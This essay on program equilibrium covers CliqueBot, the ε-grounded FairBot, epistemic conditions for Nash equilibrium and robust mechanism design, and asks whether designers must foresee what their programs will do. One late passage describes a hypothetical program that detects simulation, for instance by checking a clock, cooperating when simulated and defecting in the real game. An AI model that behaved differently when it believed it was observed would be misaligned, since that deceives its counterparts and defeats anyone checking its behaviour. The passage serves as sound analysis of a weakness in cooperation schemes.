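# Whether equilibrium analysis requires designers to foresee what their agents will do

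## Designers, their programs, and the claim that equilibrium needs foresight

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central tool is the equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. The textbook parties are people or firms that act for themselves, but people also delegate decisions to things such as a bidding program on an auction site, a set of company bylaws or an AI system. The analysis then involves both the program that acts (bylaws count as one here) and the designer, the person or institution that chose it. Theorists often treat the designers as the players and ask which programs they would choose in equilibrium. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, objected that this makes little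 sense if the designers cannot foresee what their programs will do when those programs interact.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its one equilibrium

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game for two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives it a setting from computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping his own space closed while the other opens up. In numbers (the first in each cell goes to the player who picks the row):

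| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response to a given action of the other player is the action that yields the highest payoff against it. Here defection is the best response to cooperation, since it yields 3 rather than 2, and to defection, since it yields 1 rather than 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

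A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other. Let u₁(a, b) be what player 1 gets when she plays a and her opponent plays b. Then (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every action a open to her, and the matching condition holds for player 2. Mutual cooperation fails because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. The two cells where only one player cooperates fail because that player could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Only mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. Randomising does not help either. With these payoffs, defection yields exactly one point more than cooperation whatever the opponent does, so a player who cooperates with probability p gives up p points on average.

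The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the game is called a dilemma because two rational players get 1 each, when two irrational players could have had 2 each.

### The program game

Instead of choosing actions themselves, players can submit computer programs that choose for them. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games at Carnegie Mellon University, explained to Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that this alone doesn't change the game. A program that runs in circles ten times and then cooperates is still just cooperating. The game changes once each program can read the other's source code, the text that determines what a program does, before it acts.

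The two designers submit their programs simultaneously. A computer gives each program the other program's text. Each program reads that text and outputs C or D, and the designers receive the payoffs in the table above. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the base game here, and the game between the designers is the program game.

The notation of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, makes this exact. Let run(p‖q) be the action that program p outputs when it reads program q. The outcome map takes a pair of programs to a pair of actions:

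outcome(p, q) = (run(p‖q), run(q‖p))

Designer 1's payoff in the program game is then U₁(p, q) = u₁(outcome(p, q)), which is designer 1's base-game payoff from what the two programs do.

Critch and colleagues give a simple introductory example with two programs. Each receives its opponent's code as input, but CooperateBot returns C and DefectBot returns D whatever that code is. When they play each other, the outcome is (C, D), so CooperateBot's designer gets 0 and DefectBot's gets 3.

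The outcome map has a value for every pair of programs only if every program halts and returns an action, and theorists ensure this in different ways. Tennenholtz writes his programs in a small language without loops, so every program halts. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs that all halt on one another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a default action, such as D, for a program that never halts.

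CooperateBot and DefectBot make no use of what they read. CliqueBot does: it compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz traces the trick to John von Neumann's account of the double role of a computer program, which is a set of instructions and also a file that other programs can read. With CliqueBot added, a program game restricted to three programs has nine cells:

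| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left match the original Prisoner's Dilemma, because choosing a program that always plays one action is the same as choosing that action.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither designer would gain by changing only their own. The table contains two. DefectBot against DefectBot gives each designer 1, and CliqueBot against CliqueBot gives each 2. Both remain equilibria even if the designers may submit any halting program. No program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. CliqueBot defects against any program with a different text, so switching away from CliqueBot would reduce a designer's payoff from 2 to at most 1. Cooperation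 is therefore stable in this game, even though the programs play only once and no equilibrium of the base game supports it.

Tennenholtz went on to prove that, in any base game, program equilibria can deliver every combination of payoffs that the players could obtain by some choice of strategies, so long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold him to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a pair in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the designers average 1.2 and 2.4. The designer who averages 1.2 still cannot do better, because the opposing program responds to any departure by defecting, which would leave him with at most 1.

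The idea of program equilibrium predates the term. Preston McAfee described the setting in 1984, Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Ariel Rubinstein in a section of a 1998 book. Tennenholtz's paper followed in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that the CliqueBot solution appears in all four. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with developing it formally. Critch and colleagues prefer the label "open-source game theory", which they use for the study of programs that read each other's code, whether or not the programs are chosen in equilibrium.

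### The argument of 2022

Work on AI agents has taken over the picture of designers as players. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, for instance, treats AI developers as principals whose moves are the agents they deploy. The agents are in equilibrium when no developer has an incentive to deploy a different design, given what the others have deployed. The objection of Critch and colleagues bears on this whole way of modelling. It takes up only a few lines of their introduction, and they do not set it out step by step. Spelled out, it runs:

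1. It makes sense to model designers as being in equilibrium with one another only if they can foresee the outcomes of the games their programs play.
2. Designers of programs that reason about each other cannot foresee those outcomes without new theory.
3. So researchers should study the outcomes of such games before they study equilibria between designers, and independently of them.

According to the paper, designers who lack results of the kind it proves do not understand their agents well enough "to foresee even a single game outcome". It supports this with theorems in which programs that seem bound to cooperate defect against each other, and programs that seem bound to defect cooperate. The paper says only that such results "may be necessary" before equilibrium concepts apply in reality. This claim depends on the current state of knowledge, so each new theorem about what some pair of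 programs does makes it a little less true.

That passage offers no comparable support for the link between equilibrium and foresight. Critch and colleagues treat the link as close to obvious, and perhaps it is, but it is not part of the definition of program equilibrium. The definition is an inequality between payoffs, and whether a pair of programs satisfies it does not depend on what anyone knows. Two ignorant designers could submit such a pair by luck. Critch and colleagues must mean that the inequality is a poor model of real designers who cannot see whether it holds. It is reasonable to ask why such designers would arrive at an equilibrium pair or stay with one, though one could reply that something other than foresight might bring them there.

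The conclusion also has two parts, which depend on the premises to different degrees. The claim that outcomes come *before* equilibria is true even if designers need no foresight. To check whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium, an analyst has to know what the pair does and enough about every alternative program to rule out a gain. Nobody can do that without the outcome map. The disputed link between equilibrium and foresight matters when the analyst has worked out the map but the designers have not. If equilibrium needs foresight from the designers, the analyst's list of equilibria is of little use for predicting what such designers will do.

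The objection from Critch and colleagues applies to the program game as well as the base game. It is easy to confuse with a milder one in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), where Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that Nash equilibrium was developed without mutual transparency in mind, and so may be less relevant to AI agents whose code others can read. That concern is about applying Nash equilibrium directly to the base game, and moving to the program game is a natural response to it.

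### Two things to foresee

"Foreseeing outcomes" can mean knowing which strategy or program the other player will choose (foresight of choices) or knowing what a given pair of programs will do when they interact (foresight of outcomes).

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, players can foresee outcomes without effort because the payoff table lists the result of every pair of actions. A player who knows that both sides will defect can read from the table that each gets 1. Whoever drew up the table assumed, usually without saying so, that the players know what it contains. A player is therefore uncertain only about which action the other will choose.

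In a program game the columns are programs, and the rules do not list the payoffs in each cell, so someone has to work them out from the code. For the nine cells above this takes a few seconds each. But consider a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When it plays an exact copy of itself, each copy will cooperate only if it first proves that the other will. The two copies do the same thing, so the cell holds either 2 each or 1 each, and since both programs halt, there is a fact about which. It took a theorem to settle this, and a designer could have the exact code of both programs and still not know the answer.

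She also needs to know about more than one cell. To be sure that no other program would do better against this opponent, she has to know something about the whole column, which has one cell for every program she might have submitted. Sometimes a single observation covers them all. For example, CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so any such program earns at most 1. For programs that analyse their opponents instead of matching text, whether a similar shortcut exists depends on what people have proved about them.

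A designer can also know how every pair of programs would play without knowing which program the other designer will submit. Suppose each designer will submit CliqueBot, but two versions are in circulation, identical except for one extra space. Each version cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Both designers can fill in the whole payoff table, since each gets 2 if they submit the same version and 1 if they submit different ones. But neither knows which version the other will submit, and studying the code further won't tell them. They would have to talk, or share some reason to expect one version over the other.

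Critch and colleagues draw their evidence from single games between fully specified programs, where everyone knows what each side has submitted. The evidence therefore shows ignorance only of outcomes, and their argument works only if equilibrium between designers requires foreseeing outcomes. It would not be enough to show that players in equilibrium must know each other's choices, which is the older and more familiar worry about Nash equilibrium. Working out the outcome for every combination of programs would not by itself put the designers in equilibrium either, as the two versions of CliqueBot show.

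## What a Nash equilibrium requires players to know about each other's choices

The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not refer to what anyone knows. Knowledge becomes relevant only when someone claims that the players will choose a particular equilibrium, or tries to explain why they did. The link Critch and colleagues draw between equilibrium and foresight concerns this further claim. Game theorists have studied the claim closely, though mostly for foresight of choices.

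The stag hunt is more useful than the Prisoner's Dilemma for studying what players must know about each other's choices, because in the Prisoner's Dilemma defection is the better action whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, two hunters, Ann and Bob, each decide without seeing the other's choice whether to hunt a stag, which takes two people to catch, or a hare, which takes one.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
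|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting stag and from 3 to 0 if both were hunting hare, so both pairs of choices are equilibria. Which action is better for Ann depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to hunt stag. If she puts that probability at p, stag brings her 4p on average and hare brings her 3, so she should hunt stag when p is above 3/4 and hare when it is below.

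Ann and Bob can both act sensibly on their beliefs and still fail to reach either equilibrium. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob will hunt stag, while Bob is sure that she will hunt hare. She hunts stag and gets 0, and he hunts hare and gets 3. They can also reach an equilibrium without predicting each other's choices, for example if each tosses a coin and both coins come up hare.

### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

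Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players could know that would guarantee an equilibrium. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows his own payoff function, and knows what the others will choose, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. "Rational" means only that a player maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs, and "knowing" something means giving it probability 1. The result follows immediately, because a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best response to them, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player does this.

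If Ann knows that Bob will hunt hare, she compares 3 with 0 and hunts hare too. She doesn't need to know his payoffs, his reasons, or whether he has guessed what she will do, and she doesn't need to think he is rational. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing if they differ. In their example, both players choose D, both are rational, and each knows the other's choice. Yet the first player thinks there is an even chance that the second is choosing D by mistake, because he may think she is equally likely to choose C or D. In that case C would be worth 1 to him and D only 1/2. (D, D) is still an equilibrium despite her doubts about him.

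The observation therefore requires very little beyond players foreseeing each other's choices, but it takes that foresight as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), Tan and Werlang were among the first to object, in 1988, that players who choose simultaneously are not supposed to know each other's choices, so it is unclear how they could know them.

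Aumann and Brandenburger's main results don't require players to be certain of each other's actions. They use conjectures instead. In a two-player game, a player's conjecture is the set of probabilities they give to the other player's possible actions. Aumann and Brandenburger interpret a mixed strategy as this kind of uncertainty. If Bob's strategy is to hunt the stag with probability 3/4, he picks a definite action, and 3/4 is the probability Ann gives to his picking the stag. On the traditional interpretation, Bob leaves the decision to a randomising device.

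Their theorem for two players assumes that both players know both payoff functions, that both are rational, and what each conjectures about the other's choice. Under these conditions, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of knowledge mutual, meaning that everyone knows the facts but nobody has to know that the others know them.

The stag hunt shows how the conditions work together. Suppose Ann believes there is a 0.9 probability that Bob will hunt stag, and Bob knows this. He also knows her payoffs, so he knows that her expected payoff is 3.6 from stag and 3 from hare. Since he knows she is rational, he must be certain that she will hunt stag. But Ann knows his conjecture, his payoffs and that he is rational, so she must be certain that he will hunt stag, which contradicts her belief of 0.9.

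The same reasoning eliminates every pair of conjectures except three. Each hunter can be certain that the other will hunt stag, each can be certain that the other will hunt hare, or each can put the chance that the other will hunt stag at exactly 3/4. At 3/4, both actions have an expected payoff of 3, so neither hunter can rule out either action for the other. These three pairs are the Nash equilibria of the stag hunt, and the third is in mixed strategies.

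When both conjectures stand at 3/4, the hunters know each other's minds about as well as anyone could, but they still cannot predict what will happen. Ann may rationally hunt stag while Bob rationally hunts hare, which leaves her with nothing. Their actions are then out of equilibrium even though their beliefs are in equilibrium. So even under these generous conditions, players in equilibrium cannot always foresee each other's choices.

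Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether anyone can know another person's conjecture. They imagine a woman buying a car who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They add that they don't want to make too much of the story.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. Two players may disagree about what a third will do, and a player may think that two other players' actions are correlated. The theorem for this case therefore adds a common prior, meaning that the players' probabilities differ only because they have received different information. It also requires common knowledge of the conjectures, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

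One of the paper's examples shows why mutual knowledge of conjectures is not enough with three players. Two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A third player, Matt, can take a safe 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In the only Nash equilibrium, each coin is equally likely to show either side, independently of the other. The bet is then worth 1.5, so Matt takes the safe 2. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a situation with a common prior in which everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show either side, everyone knows everyone's conjecture, and the players' rationality is common knowledge. But Matt thinks the coins will match with probability 3/4, so the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it.

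Later work has changed the conditions, but they are still not easy to satisfy. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) credits Barelli, Hellman, and Bach and Tsakas with versions that need somewhat less common knowledge. In *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, Ismail (2022) dropped the common prior, arguing that nobody knows how players would arrive at one before the game. Ismail asked whether players could all know that everyone is rational and that everyone's beliefs will turn out to be correct. These two assumptions are generally inconsistent, but they are compatible in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

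All of these conditions are sufficient for equilibrium, but none is necessary, as the hunters with their coins show. Foresight of choices is therefore one reason to expect an equilibrium, and probably the one theorists understand best. Showing that designers lack foresight removes that reason, but there may be others. For example, populations can gradually reach equilibrium without anyone forecasting anything, and players can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, where their experience never contradicts their mistaken beliefs.

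These theorems also require designers to foresee outcomes, because each player has to know his own payoff function. A hunter can read his from the table, but a designer in the program game knows hers only if she knows what the programs will do when they interact.

Aumann and Brandenburger acknowledge that a player's payoff could depend on circumstances unknown to him. They suggest filling each cell with the payoff the player *expects*, which he almost certainly knows. A designer who thinks two proof-searching programs are equally likely to both cooperate or both defect would then write 1.5. The theorems still hold, but they now describe the game as the designers imagine it. If the designers have guessed wrongly, their programs can be in equilibrium in the imagined game even though one designer would in fact have earned more with a different program.

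### What rationality alone leaves open

Suppose now that Ann and Bob's rationality and payoffs are common knowledge, and that they have no other basis for predicting each other's choices. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what players in this position might do.

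Their answer is the set of rationalizable strategies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent, and that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs restricted in the same way. Bernheim defends this standard by arguing that a player who chooses without knowing the opponent's choice can't be expected to pick what turns out to be best, so rationality requires only a choice that some consistent set of beliefs would justify.

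Ann can justify hunting hare by supposing that Bob will hunt hare, because he supposes that she will, because he supposes that she supposes that he will. She can justify hunting stag by the same reasoning, with stag in place of hare. Both actions are therefore rationalizable for both hunters, and any of the four cells may result, including the two in which one hunter gets nothing. Ann cannot infer anything about what Bob will do in this game from common knowledge of rationality.

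In other games it tells the players something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three actions each (the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff):

| | Bob: l | Bob: c | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: x** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: z** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob always gets 0 from r and more from l, so a rational Bob won't choose r. Ann's only reason to choose z is the 4 she would get against r. Once she knows that Bob is rational, z is worth 0 to her and x is worth at least 1, so she drops z. Elimination stops there, with two actions left for each player. Of the four remaining outcomes, only (x, l) and (y, c) are Nash equilibria, and Ann and Bob can't rely on rationality to avoid the other two.

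Having only one Nash equilibrium in a game doesn't by itself give rational players a reason to expect it. Bernheim constructs a game with four strategies per player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players use their second strategy and get 3 each. The first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because they justify one another in a cycle. If both players stick to those two strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, more than they get in equilibrium.

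Bernheim allows that players often reach an equilibrium, but argues that when they do, something other than rationality has shaped their expectations. For example, players who can talk beforehand may agree on an equilibrium, and nobody who expects the others to keep the agreement has a reason to break it.

A shared background may also help players predict each other's choices. Bernheim borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged where. Two natives both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists both go to the Empire State Building. But a native who has to meet a tourist can't tell which place to choose, even if each knows the other's habits. The designers with two versions of CliqueBot have the same problem.

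### Dominance as a substitute for forecasting

A player with a dominant action doesn't need to predict what the other players will do. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, cooperation is strictly dominated, so it is not a best response to any belief about the opponent's choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this holds only if the player believes the other's choice does not depend on hers. If Ann thinks Bob can see her choice and will match it, she is comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the first gives her 2 and the second gives her 1, so cooperation can be rational.

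The program game creates this kind of dependence because each program can act on the other's text, so no program is dominant. For any program p, there is an opponent that cooperates with the exact text of p and defects against everything else. A designer facing this opponent gets at least 2 by submitting p and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so p is the only best response.

Every program, including CooperateBot, is the only best response to some opposing program. That opposing program is itself the only best response to another, and so on without end, so every program in the unrestricted program game is rationalizable. In the base game, a player doesn't need to foresee the other's choice because rationality alone determines her own. Designers who move to the program game gain the chance of stable cooperation, but they can no longer rely on rationality alone to determine their choice,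 because even common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any program.

An auction shows what dominance is worth to someone who writes the rules that others play by. (Economists often call such a person a designer too, but "rule-maker" avoids confusion with the designers of programs.) Two bidders want an item that is worth 10 to one of them and 7 to the other. In a second-price auction the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. The table gives what the bidder with value 10 gains from three possible bids:

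| | She bids 8 | She bids 10 | She bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival bids 7** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Rival bids 9** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rival bids 11** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. Bidding below her value risks losing an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her, and bidding above it risks winning at a loss. Bidding her value of 10 is at least as good as any other bid whatever the rival does, and sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant. Bidding 7 is weakly dominant for the rival for the same reason. If both bid their values, the bidder who values the item more wins it and pays 7. The rule-maker doesn't need to know either value, or what the bidders think of each other, to predict that the bidder with the higher value will win.

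Dominance rules out outcomes here that Nash equilibrium allows. Suppose the bidder with value 7 bids 20 and the other bids 0. The low-value bidder gets the item for nothing, and the high-value bidder would have to pay 20 to take it from him, so neither gains by changing only their own bid. This is also a Nash equilibrium, but it gives the item to the bidder who values it less. A rule-maker can set it aside because each bidder has a bid that does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent bids, and neither is using it.

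In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even when she wins. To gain anything she has to bid less, and how much less depends on what she expects her rival to bid. Suppose the bidder with value 10 thinks that her rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 7. A bid of b, up to 7, wins with probability b/7 and gains her 10 − b if it wins, so her average gain is (10 − b)b/7, which is highest at b = 5.

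If she thinks the rival's bid lies between 4 and 7, her average gain is (10 − b)(b − 4)/3, and her best bid is 7. If she holds the first forecast but the rival bids 6, she loses, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The rule-maker would have to know the bidders' forecasts of each other's bids, as well as their values, to predict the result.

The second-price bidder still needs to know the rules. If she mistook the auction for a first-price one, she would bid too low, and thinking about her rival would not correct the error. A player with a dominant action does not need to foresee what others will choose, but she can recognise that the action is dominant only if she knows enough about what each combination of actions leads to.

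### Rules that do not depend on participants' beliefs

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that seeks rules under which self-interested participants produce the result a rule-maker wants. Theorists can often find rules that work well if participants hold particular beliefs about one another, but badly otherwise. In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson objected that game theorists assume too much to be common knowledge, such as the probabilities one bidder assigns to another's values. He argued that the theory would come closer to reality only as they weakened these assumptions, a view economists now call the Wilson doctrine.

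In his Nobel lecture, Wilson (2024) recalled that he had relied on game theory because it allows "precise specification of who knows what when". But an analyst who has to specify what every participant believes about every other will usually have to invent some of those beliefs, and a rule that depends on the invented ones may fail in practice.

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris took up the same complaint and asked what a rule-maker can achieve whatever the participants believe. They compared this with a demanding standard, ex post implementation. It requires that each participant's prescribed behaviour, such as an honest report, be best for her whatever information the others have, so long as they also behave as prescribed. She still has to expect the others to be honest, but she needs no view about what they know or believe. If each participant can know her own value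 without anyone else's information, as in the auction above, an honest report that meets this standard is also dominant.

Bergemann and Morris found that, in a broad class of cases, a rule-maker can achieve a goal under all possible beliefs exactly when she can achieve it ex post. This equivalence holds when the goal prescribes a single outcome for each combination of the participants' information. It also holds in settings with money where the rule-maker may impose any payments she likes. The equivalence does not hold in general, and it fails in some cases where the payments have to balance.

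The drawback of belief-free rules is also easiest to see when payments must balance. Two neighbours consider a street lamp that costs 10. It is worth 8 to one and 7 to the other, so they should build it. To make honest reports dominant, a rule-maker can build the lamp whenever the reported values add up to at least 10, and charge each neighbour the cost minus the *other's* reported value. The first neighbour then pays 3 and the second pays 2. Neither can change their own price by lying, and an honest report gets each of them the lamp exactly when it is worth at least that price to them. But the two payments bring in only 5, so somebody else has to pay the other 5. In 1980 Mark Walker proved more generally that no mechanism with dominant strategies can guarantee fully optimal public decisions.

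Voting rules, which don't use payments, are more limited. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more candidates can win, the only rules that always make an honest ballot each voter's best choice are those that let one fixed voter decide the election.

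## What reading another program's code lets a designer foresee

Bidders in an auction can tell from the rules what each combination of bids leads to, but designers in the program game have to work out what each combination of programs leads to by reading source code. This is easiest when the programs only compare texts, and still manageable for many programs that run each other.

### Programs that compare texts

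To check that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium, a designer needs to know only that she earns exactly 2 when two copies meet and at most 1 if she submits any other program. She doesn't need to read the other programs' code, so the bound of 1 holds even for programs too complicated for anyone to analyse.

The same trick underlies Tennenholtz's theorem about which payoffs program equilibria can deliver in other base games, a kind of result economists call a folk theorem. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it, program equilibria can deliver exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them on average, with any randomising done independently by each player. They are individually rational if each player gets at least her minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold her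 to when she responds to them as well as she can.

The proof for two players is short. Suppose the strategies s₁ and s₂ produce the payoffs v₁ and v₂, each at least that player's minimax payoff. Both designers submit the same program text, which contains instructions for both roles. If the opponent's text matches its own, the program plays s₁ or s₂, depending on its role. Otherwise it plays the strategy that holds the opponent to her minimax payoff. A designer who submits anything else therefore gets at most her minimax payoff, so she cannot gain.

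Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that she has a strategy that secures this payoff on average, whatever the opponent does, and she can always submit a program that plays it and ignores the opponent's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that program is DefectBot, which secures a payoff of 1.

So even in a complicated base game, a designer needs to know only the outcome of one matched pair and a bound, and she can compute the bound from the base game's payoffs without looking at any program. The programs must also halt, which Tennenholtz's loop-free language guarantees. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* instead allows general computer programs, lowers payoffs according to the computation time the programs use, and still proves a folk theorem.

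CliqueBot makes outcomes very easy to foresee, but each designer has to predict the other's choice down to the last character, as the two versions that differ by one space showed. Critch and colleagues cite an earlier judgement by Patrick LaVictoire and others that the test for an exact copy is too fragile for practical use.

Designers can lose most of the gains from cooperation by choosing different versions of CliqueBot. If n versions with different texts are in circulation and each designer picks one at random with equal chances, their programs match with probability 1/n. Each designer then earns 1 + 1/n on average, which is 1.01 with 100 versions. This is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, because every version does equally well and any other program earns at most 1. With 100 versions, the programs defect 99 times in 100 even though each designer has the right probabilities for what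 the other will submit.

### Programs that run each other

Cooperation would be sturdier if it depended on what the other program does rather than on how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls cooperation robust when it doesn't require identical source code, and achieves it with programs that reason in formal logic. A more direct approach is to run the other program and see what it does.

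A designer can work out in seconds how some programs will play against each other. For example, a program that runs its opponent with its own text as input and copies the result will cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot. It will also defect against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects when it reads a text different from its own.

When the copying program meets itself, though, it runs its opponent, which runs its opponent, and so on without end. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the code, but the computation never reaches either. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, each designer gets a payoff of 1.

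Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by making the program cooperate without running its opponent, with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent and copies its action, as before. Later papers call this program the ε-grounded FairBot.

When two copies meet, each program in the chain of simulations has probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain continues past n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both designers get 2. A chain contains 1/ε programs on average, which is 10 when ε is 0.1 and 100 when ε is 0.01.

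To see whether another program could do better, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability c against the ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player starts from 1, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to the other's payoff. The opponent's designer therefore gets, on average,

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 1 + 2ε + c(1 − 2ε)

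This rises with c when ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is then the best response. Three values of ε give:

| | Opponent always defects (c = 0) | Opponent cooperates half the time (c = 0.5) | Opponent always cooperates (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0.1** | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| **ε = 0.5** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **ε = 0.6** | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |

The limit of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and a lone defector gets 4. Defecting against FairBot then yields 1 + 3ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 2/3.

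The formula gives a designer a bound on a whole column of the payoff table, as CliqueBot's text comparison does. Every program that halts against FairBot has some value of c, and if ε is below 1/2, no value of c earns more than 2. She therefore doesn't need to know c for any particular program or understand how that program works. To earn 2, she only needs a program that cooperates with FairBot, and programs with many different texts do.

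The designers therefore don't have to predict each other's choices nearly as precisely. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, they can even use different values of ε, as long as neither exceeds the limit and at least one is above zero. FairBot also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs, while CliqueBot defects against all of them.

Running a program also takes less understanding than reading it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, though another program can still run it. A designer who has the code of both programs can likewise run them before she submits hers. This tells her about only one pair of programs at a time, so she still needs something like the formula above to know that no other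 program would have done better.

FairBot can be exploited, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Against DefectBot, its designer averages 1 − ε, or 0.9 when ε is 0.1, whereas she would have earned 1 by submitting DefectBot herself. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. Oesterheld argues that simulation is still more efficient than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be more efficient if it starts with hypotheses that resolve the circular reasoning.

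The calculation also assumes that the opponent behaves in a simulation as it does in the actual game. This has to be true in the model, because the opponent receives the same input both times and can't distinguish the two. If it could, perhaps by checking a clock, it could cooperate whenever FairBot simulated it and defect in the actual game. FairBot would then always cooperate, and the defecting program would earn its designer 3.

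### More than two players

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and each program further out responds to the round before. He generalised this to turn strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. But these programs respond only to the previous round, and they support a narrower range of equilibria than Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

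With three players, these programs can run into a worse problem, which is that their simulations never end. Suppose each program cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each program starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the tenth level down has about 357 simulations on average. A program halts only if it cooperates at once or both of its simulations halt, so the probability h that everything eventually halts satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The relevant solution is ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 here, so the computation never ends with probability 8/9.

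Simulating just one opponent, chosen at random, avoids the explosion and works in some games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a game in which it fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which changes nobody's payoff, or punish one of the other two by moving 3 points from that player to the other. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, her payoff depends on how the others respond:

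| | Player 3 cooperates | Player 3 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 11 | 8 |
| **Player 1 punishes player 2** | 8 | 5 |

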